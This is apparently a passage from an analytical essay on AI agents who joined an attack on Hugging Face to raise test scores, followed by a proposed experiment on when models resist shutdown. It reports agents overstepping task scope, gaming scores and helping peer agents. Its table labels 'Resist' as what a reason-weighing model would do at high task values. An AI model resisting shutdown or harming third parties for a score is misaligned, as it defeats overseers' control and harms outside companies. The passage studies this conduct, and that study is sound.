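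The attack did great harm for the sake of a test score. Whether it was out of proportion to that goal depends on whether we judge by the facts or by what the agents believed. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer did not include the check that the agents feared, and the agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed. The attack therefore couldn't improve their scores, so judged by the facts, the agents had no instrumental reason to carry it out.

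The agents' beliefs could give them some reason to join the attack. Suppose that passing is worth 1 to an agent, that it sees no honest way to pass, and that it thinks joining would raise its chance of passing by 0.02. Its reason to join then weighs 0.02, which is enough if nothing counts against joining. The reason would be stronger if the agent also cared about its peers. If it valued each of 700 agents' passing at 1, and joining raised each one's chance by 0.01, its reason would weigh 7. That is more than the value of its own task, but much less than 700, the combined value of all their tasks.

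Some agents did weigh their options like this when their own task was at stake. One decided against a risky trick after estimating that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20 per cent. Another reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", and then gave up its own run to gather information for the others.

The agents seldom weighed the harm to Hugging Face in the same way. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR found none that had concluded it was intended, so a misread instruction doesn't explain the attack. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, but ethical concerns rarely stopped an agent. In the first calculation above, an agent that gave even 0.03 to leaving other companies alone would have had enough reason to refuse.

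Some evidence also suggests a trained tendency to persist. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful. OpenAI describes the main model involved as highly persistent. But a habit of finishing tasks doesn't fully explain why some agents abandoned their own to help others. The transcripts seem to contain both calculation and habit, and they don't show how much each contributed.

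### A task worth 10 and a task worth 100

Testing the bound would require varying the value of the end while keeping everything else the same, and none of these studies does that. The DeepMind team changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and Anthropic changed the model's goal and what it knew about its replacement. Removing language that emphasises the goal comes closest, but it doesn't show how much less the model then values its task.

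A better test would fix the penalty for resisting shutdown and vary both the value of the task and the chance that staying on would help. For example, the instructions could state clearly that a model loses 20 points for resisting.

| Value of the task | Rise in the chance of finishing | Weight of staying on | What a model that weighs reasons should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | Comply |
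| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | Comply |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | Resist |
| 100 | 0.9 | 90 | Resist |

The bound implies that the 10-point task can never justify resisting shutdown, however much staying on would help. Attenuation implies that the 100-point task justifies resisting only if staying on raises the chance of completing it by more than 0.2. A model with a habit of finishing tasks would resist about as often for 10 points as for 100, and a model that had merely misread earlier instructions would comply in every row.

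Researchers would first have to check that the model cares about the points, for example by offering it choices between tasks when no shutdown is expected. Without this check, they could mistake a model that ignores the points and finishes every task it begins for one that gives a means more weight than the goal it serves.
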